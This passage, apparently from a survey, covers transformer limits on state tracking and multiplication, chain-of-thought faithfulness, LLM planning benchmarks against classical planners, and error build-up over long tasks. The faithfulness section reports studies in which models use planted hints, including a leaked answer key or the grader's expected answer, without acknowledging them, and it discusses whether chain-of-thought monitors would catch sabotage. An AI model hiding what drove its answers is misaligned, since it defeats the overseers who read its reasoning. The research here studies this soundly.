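A theorem about what transformers can represent shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. He and colleagues tested networks on a task that a network with a fixed number of layers can in principle solve for any number of moves. At 128 moves, their networks without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and they guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

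He and colleagues also trained networks to write down the arrangement only once every few moves, and these did no better than guessing. A four-layer network should easily be able to combine a few moves, since such networks could follow about 30 without writing anything. This too looks like a failure of training.

Multiplication gives another example. To multiply 47 by 38, start with the units, where 7 × 8 = 56, so write 6 and carry 5. The tens column is 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 = 53, and the carry makes it 58, so write 8 and carry 5. The hundreds are 4 × 3 + 5 = 17, which gives 1,786. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits and so on, the total for column k is

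total_k = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

In long multiplication, the last digit of each column's total goes into the answer and the rest carries over. Even the tens digit of 47 × 38 depends on all four digits. In longer multiplications, a network must combine many digits that are far apart in the text.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared two ways of training a network to multiply without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers did not teach the network to combine all the distant digits it needed. A second network did learn to combine them after starting with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed during training.

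### Multiplication before and after reasoning models

The best-known evidence that language models lack general procedures predates reasoning models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions didn't help with the larger ones.

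Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training and joined the results, without a general procedure for multiplying. They called this linearized subgraph matching, because they drew each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result points to the results that use it. The fragments needed for a test problem had appeared in training more often when the model solved the problem than when it failed. The models also learned patterns that give part of the answer with little computation, such as that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3 per cent of correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake.

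The evidence about fragments is a correlation, and problems made of common fragments might be easier for some other reason. Dziri and colleagues could not inspect the models' activations. The mistakes in the working are stronger evidence, because a model that relied on its written steps should seldom reach the right answer after getting one wrong. Dziri and colleagues also argued that small errors would compound over long calculations, though how quickly depends on the error rate at each step.

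Models have improved a great deal since then. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models tested now get over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but leading models still need it for five-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models' accuracy stayed above 50 per cent up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four and every model failed at fifteen.

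The errors of small models still follow patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several on 16,991 multiplications. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. In the higher digits, more of the errors were off by one, as a mistaken carry would produce. The parity pattern would make sense if the models track parity separately from the exact digit, as the two-step circle in the addition studies would allow.

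People doing long multiplication also reuse fragments, such as the memorised product 7 × 8. The question is whether a model can combine familiar steps into a longer calculation than any it has practised. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) tested this with sequences of simple operations on symbols. Models that learned to write each step could solve longer, unfamiliar combinations, unlike models trained without written steps.

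Liang and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of the final answer. If each step writes k tokens, then

final error ≤ C × k × (error at step 1 + error at step 2 + … + error at the last step)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model can therefore solve a long problem without ever having seen one like it, provided it is accurate enough on each step. The text must also contain everything the next step needs. In the cup problem, the model has to write where the ball is after each swap, because copying out the swap would tell it nothing new. This is necessary but may not be sufficient, since the worked solutions that Dziri and colleagues used also contained intermediate results.

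Large reasoning models depend heavily on what they write. He and colleagues let four open models finish reasoning about mathematics problems, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. On harder competition problems from 2024, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell by 82 points. Some of the fall could have occurred because the models had not been trained to answer after a page of filler, but other changes to the text also suggest that the models rely on it. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its reasoning on the competition problems, it got 33 per cent right, and the answer already appeared in 38 per cent of those halves.

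The same models are still poor at tracking. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five-object problem in words, as a series of rotations. With full reasoning, the model was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. Without reasoning, it was right at most 3 per cent of the time, even after four rotations, which a single pass could in principle handle.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

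The theorems show that the content of the text can be essential, but they don't require that a person could understand it or that it describes the model's method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, it was explaining a sum it had already done. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it has a better chance of describing the method accurately than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, meaning that a person can follow the text, and from coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed.

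Faithfulness is hard to check directly because nobody knows the model's true method. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested it indirectly by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning said so. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

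Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted the rate poorly.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. The model may also have changed since the first study, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements. A second judging method shows how much the rate depends on the judge. It accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the other cases to a panel of three language models.

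| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude (%) | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

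The gap is largest for the expert's opinion. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is a stricter test than checking for a keyword. A model could mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and a reader might conclude that the professor had made no difference.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed.

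Similar omissions occur without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models give the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, and a general tendency to say yes may explain the answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this study, but not completely faithful.

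### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a team that includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, avoided this problem by training models to write in an exact format. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. For each maze, the researchers ran A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded its steps. A* explores the cells with the lowest value of

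f = g + h

first, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The record, called a trace, lists each cell the algorithm considers, with its g and h. A program can check every line of such a trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers to write a trace and then a path through a maze. They trained another set of models on examples that paired the right path with a trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path. "Caves" are open spaces made by a random walk, unlike either kind of training maze.

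| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in the test | No traces (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did as well as the models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. The researchers also took the random-walls model trained on correct traces and used reinforcement learning to reward it for its paths alone. Its accuracy on the same kind of maze rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

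Nobody has shown how an irrelevant trace helps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy dropped when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all. The extra tokens may also give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, or carry information about the maze in a form the checking program doesn't recognise. The model also writes its path one move at a time, so it gets many forward passes while writing the answer itself.

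The meaning of the text seems to matter more in long calculations. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati co-authored, repeated the swap with artificial school mathematics problems. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15 per cent of the time.

| Operations in the problem | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
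|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer, all problems | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Exactly 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 |

Models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30 per cent of those with eleven, so the nonsense they wrote barely helped on long problems. Their high average came from short problems, which a model can probably solve in its activations while writing nonsense.

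The models' written reasoning didn't have to be a valid solution for their answers to be right. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled some of the words in the training traces, at a level they call 10 per cent, the models still got 83.9 per cent of the 20-operation problems right, though none of their traces passed the validity check. At the 30 per cent level, accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent. A trace can apparently contain the intermediate results a model needs without being a valid derivation.

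Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid ones either. Correct answers nearly always came with valid traces on familiar problems, but on the longest problems 31.6 per cent of correct answers came with invalid ones. More than half of these invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic but used the wrong quantity. Suppose a marsh contains 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that counts a manatee's organs by starting from the number of manatees will get the right number only because the two quantities happen to be equal, and a reader checking the sums wouldn't find the mistake.

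The check is strict: one wrong line makes a whole trace invalid, even though a reader may still be able to learn most of what happened from it. The models are also small and learned to imitate a fixed format, whereas large reasoning models develop their own way of writing during reinforcement learning. Still, the experiments show that a text can improve a model's answers even when it isn't the valid argument it appears to be.

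### When the model has to write

In the hint experiments, a model could use the hint without writing anything. Choosing answer B because a professor chose B takes one forward pass, and the reasoning that follows may be an argument for a choice already made. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the earlier failures. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to put its reasoning into the text, where a person or program can look for it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), monitors were perfect or nearly perfect in Emmons and colleagues' experiments on such tasks.

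The cup problem shows why this is plausible. A model tracking a ball through a hundred swaps must write down the ball's position if its layers can't keep track of it. But this applies only to the part of the reasoning that the model has to write out. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis that requires converting laboratory values into familiar units. The model may need to write out the conversion, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass without mentioning it.

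They tested this with difficult diagnosis problems, using four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. To find out whether a fact about the patient mattered, they removed it and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

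R = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

If a model is right in 50 per cent of runs when the notes give the patient's sex and 40 per cent when they don't, R is (50 − 40)/50, or 0.2. The patient's sex then influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If this influence appears in the written reasoning for only 2 per cent of the correct answers, the reasoning reveals it in at most a tenth of the answers it affected.

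Among correct answers that needed written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent and one clinical fact influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either, so someone auditing the diagnoses for bias could read all of it and miss these influences. The omission isn't necessarily deceptive, since a doctor might also leave out the patient's sex because it seems obvious. The method used to measure these influences works only on averages, because it can't identify which answers were affected.

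The results of Emmons and colleagues may still hold for a narrower range of cases. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible when the model has to spend many consecutive forward passes on the influence itself. A plan to sabotage a program might take that much work, while a slight preference for one answer would not. They have not tested this prediction, and it assumes that training leaves the model's reasoning readable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

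## How well language models produce valid plans

A program can check a language model's plan without reading the model's written reasoning, which may not show how the model reached the plan. The program needs an exact description of the problem, which planning researchers usually write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL dates from a 1998 competition between planning programs.

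### Describing a task and checking a plan

A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal, so many tasks can share one domain. In the Paris to London example, the domain file could define loading like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
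  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks that a planner fills with particular objects. The effect adds the fact that the package is in the truck and deletes the fact that it is in the city.

The checking program treats a state as the set of facts that are true at one moment. It allows an action if the set contains all the action's preconditions, and then calculates

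new state = (old state without the deleted facts) plus the added facts

In the faulty plan "drive, load, unload", driving deletes "truck at Paris" and adds "truck at London". Loading in London then requires "package at London", which isn't in the set, so the program rejects the plan at its second step. VAL, the checker most of the field uses, also reports which fact was missing.

A classical planner is a search program that reads the same two files. It explores the states it can reach from the start, using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to decide which to explore first. One common estimate is calculated as if actions never deleted facts. A truck that has driven from Paris to London still counts as being in Paris, so the planner can ignore return journeys and get a rough answer quickly. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026)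 found that an estimate of this kind ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plan with an average correlation of 0.93 across three domains.

A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so replacing "at" with "qx7" throughout the domain and problem files doesn't change its search. But the same change deprives a language model of the clues that ordinary names give it, so it has to work from the definitions alone.

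Debnath and colleagues took Blocksworld, a domain about rearranging stacks of blocks, and renamed its facts a few at a time. The renaming did not change the shortest plans, but the share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5 per cent with the ordinary names to 40 per cent with every fact renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or impossible.

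### From PlanBench to o1

Blocksworld became the standard test of planning in language models through PlanBench, a set of tasks that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published in 2023. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, which can be arranged in only 501 ways, and none needs more than 16 steps. When 50 people were tested, 39 produced a valid plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of the tasks, and early models solved almost none when the terms in the tasks were renamed. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such models cannot plan by themselves, but could suggest plans for other programs to check.

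Later that year, the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, but only about half of the renamed ones and about a quarter of a set that needed at least 20 steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview kept to the rules of a task better than GPT-4, but still had trouble with tasks that required spatial reasoning.

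### Gemini and GPT-5 against classical planners

The PlanBench tasks are too small to show how today's models compare with classical planners. In a study updated in May 2026, Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had plans of more than 1,000 steps.

Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not run code or use other tools. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each task. Any valid plan counted, however long, and VAL checked the models' plans.

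The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with ordinary names and 231 after renaming.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
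| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Models improved rapidly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks but no renamed ones. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, solved 157 ordinary tasks and 93 renamed ones.

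Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is less secure than the improvement since GPT-4.1. With only one attempt per task, nobody can tell how much of the lead is luck, and some of the results are odd. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 31 Spanner tasks with ordinary names and 41 after renaming. Chance could explain the rise, or the model may have reasoned more carefully about unfamiliar names. The total also depends on the mix of domains. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain could have used them to solve 253 tasks.

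### Recipes and search

Even after renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in its written reasoning from their structure, for example by noticing that something could push objects around a grid. It may then have used strategies from its training. But its score fell by seven tasks in those four domains and also by seven in the other four, which it never identified in its reasoning. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its success, unless the model also recognised the other domains without mentioning them.

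In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often moves every block to the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This method moves each block at most twice, needs no search, and works however many blocks there are and whatever they are called. Language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. They did worse than the planners in Sokoban, where a push that looks helpful can make the level impossible to solve. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in Miconic a lift can carry passengers one at a time, yet Gemini failed nine tasks that all three planners solved. Those tasks can involve hundreds of passengers, so the model may have used the right method but made a mistake in a very long plan. However, GPT-5 completed one Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

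Researchers disagree about what the renamed tasks show. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the lower scores confirm that recent progress comes from knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks after the renaming, which fits that view reasonably well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer. Gemini's success on the renamed tasks is good evidence that it can work from definitions, but weaker evidence that it searches, since it could apply a recipe like the one for Blocksworld whatever the objects were called.

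The models also used far more computing than the planners. A classical planner ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Because each kind of system ran under its usual conditions, the comparison doesn't show what the planners could have done with as much computing as the models.

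### The same models on other tests

Three other studies found much weaker planning, and their models overlap with those in the comparison above.

| Model | Valid plans for the 360 ordinary tasks (%) | Score on another test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 8 to 30 on the 8-puzzle |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 0 to 2 on the 8-puzzle |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 5 on listing every possible action |

The age of the models cannot explain these differences, so the explanation has to lie in the tasks, the instructions or the scoring.

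The 5 per cent comes from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which breaks planning into eight kinds of question. One asks for every action possible in a given state. Others ask what an action would change, where a plan first goes wrong, or which action would bring the goal one step nearer. The researchers tested 15 models on 1,040 such questions. The best score for listing every possible action was 44 per cent, from o1-preview. Kokel and colleagues concluded that the models lacked even the most basic ability that planning requires.

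That conclusion is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's 157 valid plans, because every action in a valid plan has to be possible. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gave a model no credit if its list left out one action or included an impossible one. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score to 57 per cent. Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which a reasoning model can easily use up before answering.

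The researchers wanted to know whether language models could supply parts for planners that search systematically. Such a planner needs a complete list of possible actions, while a model that writes its own plan needs only one good action at a time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never produced a complete list, but it chose an action that brought the goal nearer in 78 per cent of cases. When o1-preview had to give the position of the first impossible action in a plan, it was right only 26 per cent of the time, though 86 per cent of its wrong answers were off by one, apparently because it miscounted.

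Miscounting also seems to cause the failures in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026). Each level is a straight corridor with one box, and the player only has to keep pushing in one direction. *SokoBench* tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, drawn with keyboard characters. Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. An answer had to match the shortest solution exactly, which was fair because a corridor has only one sensible plan.

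There is almost nothing to plan in such a corridor. The model has to read off how long it is and write that many moves. If it has a small chance p of miscounting at each square, its success rate in a corridor of ℓ squares will be about

(1 − p)^ℓ

If the chance of an error is 2 per cent at each square, the chance of making none is 82 per cent over 10 squares and 36 per cent over 50. Monti and colleagues found that the models often moved in the right direction but stopped in the wrong place. Sometimes a model kept repeating the same reasoning step until it ran out of tokens. In an early version of the study, the researchers suggested a fundamental limit on how far ahead the models can plan. In the published version, they instead suggest that errors accumulate and the model can't recover from them.

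How the task is presented probably matters here. A PDDL file names each object and states each fact separately, so a model doesn't have to count identical symbols in a drawing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) makes a similar point about PlanBench, ACPBench Hard and a related benchmark, which all start from PDDL tasks and differ mainly in how they present them to a model.

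Results on the 8-puzzle are harder to explain away. Eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid with one empty space, and the player must put them in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, few enough for a computer to search completely, and none needs more than 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 of these puzzles with a generous limit of 64,000 tokens.

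GPT-5-Thinking solved 8 per cent of the puzzles when given only the rules, 22 per cent with worked examples, and 30 per cent with examples that imitated a search algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle, mainly because it made invalid moves. The scoring was stricter than VAL in that it rejected solutions that returned to an earlier position, but this doesn't explain the invalid moves.

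Models that could write valid plans of several hundred steps failed at a puzzle with a 20-move solution, so plan length is evidently a poor measure of difficulty for a language model. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often disturbs another, so a player has to look ahead. But when the task is to serve sandwiches to children, preparing the next sandwich doesn't undo the ones already served.

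Newer models have similar trouble with tasks in which the order of moves matters. *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs* (Ithivatana and Bennett, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini followed short and medium-length directions accurately but did much worse when it had to find the route itself. On a smaller set of planning tasks, the stronger models ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok Expert still had difficulty pushing pallets to their places in a required order. This is consistent with the comparison with classical planners, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks.

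### Choosing one action at a time

Schepanowski and Ling asked four models to solve 8-puzzles by choosing one move at a time, and none solved a single puzzle. At each turn, the model saw the current position, a list of the valid moves and the move it had just made. It could no longer make an invalid move, and it had up to 50 turns. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run.

Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, because the instructions told the models not to repeat moves and another valid move was always available. But each turn was a separate request, so a model lost any plan it had made. It had to plan again from the new position, and its new plan might begin by undoing the last move. The same model did much better when it could write out a whole solution and, after a failure, continue from the last valid position. With feedback on its mistakes and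 the length of the shortest solution as a hint, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68 per cent of the puzzles. Its successes took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, found the same pattern in older models without reasoning training. They described 50 tasks to the models in ordinary language and used hidden PDDL versions to check the results. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan and 16 when it acted through tools, one action at a time.

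In this study the models kept a record of everything they had done, and they could have written a full plan before acting. They could also ask for the current state at any point, but did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Most failures happened when a model attempted an impossible action, which ended the task immediately. The researchers think the models committed too early, acting on beliefs about the state that they seldom checked.

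### Validity, shortest plans and impossible tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks. Classical planners also fail on many tasks, but a language model may return an invalid plan, so someone has to check each plan before relying on it.

A checker can only test a plan against the description it is given. In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to describe each Sokoban corridor in PDDL and passed the description to a classical planner, which improved the results only modestly. The planner worked correctly, and badly written PDDL caused only seven errors, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. The resulting plan was valid for the corridor described but didn't work in the real one.

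No language model can yet guarantee the shortest plan either. Gemini's Blocksworld recipe, which moves every block to the table and then rebuilds, can be very wasteful. If four blocks stand in one stack and the goal is only to put the top block on the table, the recipe takes five moves instead of one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that 83 per cent of their models' successful plans were as short as possible, but most of those tasks were small. An optimal classical planner guarantees the shortest plan because it keeps searching until it has ruled out every shorter one. Corrêa and colleagues did not test for shortest plans, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding them.

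Some tasks have no solution. If the destination city has no truck, for example, nobody can deliver a package from the airport to an address in that city. A classical planner can prove this by searching every reachable state and finding none that meets the goal, and it can produce a certificate for another program to check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks and told the models that they could declare a task impossible. The models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). They wrongly called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts, so they almost always tried to produce a plan, whether or not one existed.

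The reasoning model o1-preview did somewhat better in 2024, when it recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks as impossible. Newer models may recognise many more, but the comparison with classical planners did not test this ability in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, because it counted only the valid plans they found. Even a correct answer of "impossible" would not be a proof, and the user would still need a way to check it.

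## Carrying out a long sequence of steps without error

A valid plan is only useful if someone can carry it out, and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. Language models can write valid plans of several hundred steps, so they can evidently get through that many without an error. How much further they could go depends on their error rate per step and on whether anything catches the errors.

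### How small errors add up

The formula for miscounting in a Sokoban corridor applies to any task that a single mistake ruins. If a system gets each step right with probability p, then over t steps

success rate = p^t

A system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step will complete 90 per cent of ten-step tasks, 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks and less than 1 per cent of 500-step tasks.

For a chosen success rate s, the horizon length H, counted in steps, satisfies p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives

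H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy at each step (%) | Steps completed with 50% success | With 80% success | With 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes its 50 per cent horizon, the number of steps it can complete without error half the time, ten times as long. When errors are rare, this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks models can complete could therefore keep growing exponentially while their scores on short tests barely move. The horizon is much shorter when a task requires higher reliability. A system that gets through 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 if it has to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

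Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if each token a language model writes has a fixed chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer is right shrinks exponentially with its length.

The argument assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate would be 0.1 per cent, and its 50 per cent horizon would be 693 steps instead of 69. Its chance of success would still decline exponentially, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether it becomes small after a hundred steps or ten million. Assuming a constant error rate may also be too optimistic, because errors could become more common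 as a task goes on.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured execution alone by giving models both the plan and the facts. The facts were a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan was a series of these words. The researchers named one word each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "plant" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the correct totals after "plant" and then "chair" are 34 and 22.

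Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most 95.5 per cent per turn, noticeably worse than on its first turn. The models therefore became less accurate as they went along. The researchers also scored each update against the model's own previous answer, right or wrong, so the decline wasn't just due to carrying forward wrong totals.

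The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost always right, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

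Reasoning models seem to avoid the problem. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. They may also have been less exposed to the pattern, because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

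The researchers then gave each model all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't handle more than six words. The table gives the results for four reasoning models, with the error rate that would produce each result if the rate were constant and the errors independent.

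| Model | Steps completed with 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 18.6 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would both score above 99.9 per cent on a test of single additions, yet GPT-5's horizon is five times as long. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may have longer horizons.

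Keeping a running sum is easier than most long work in one respect, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real work there are many possible actions at each step, and some mistakes are easy to undo.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

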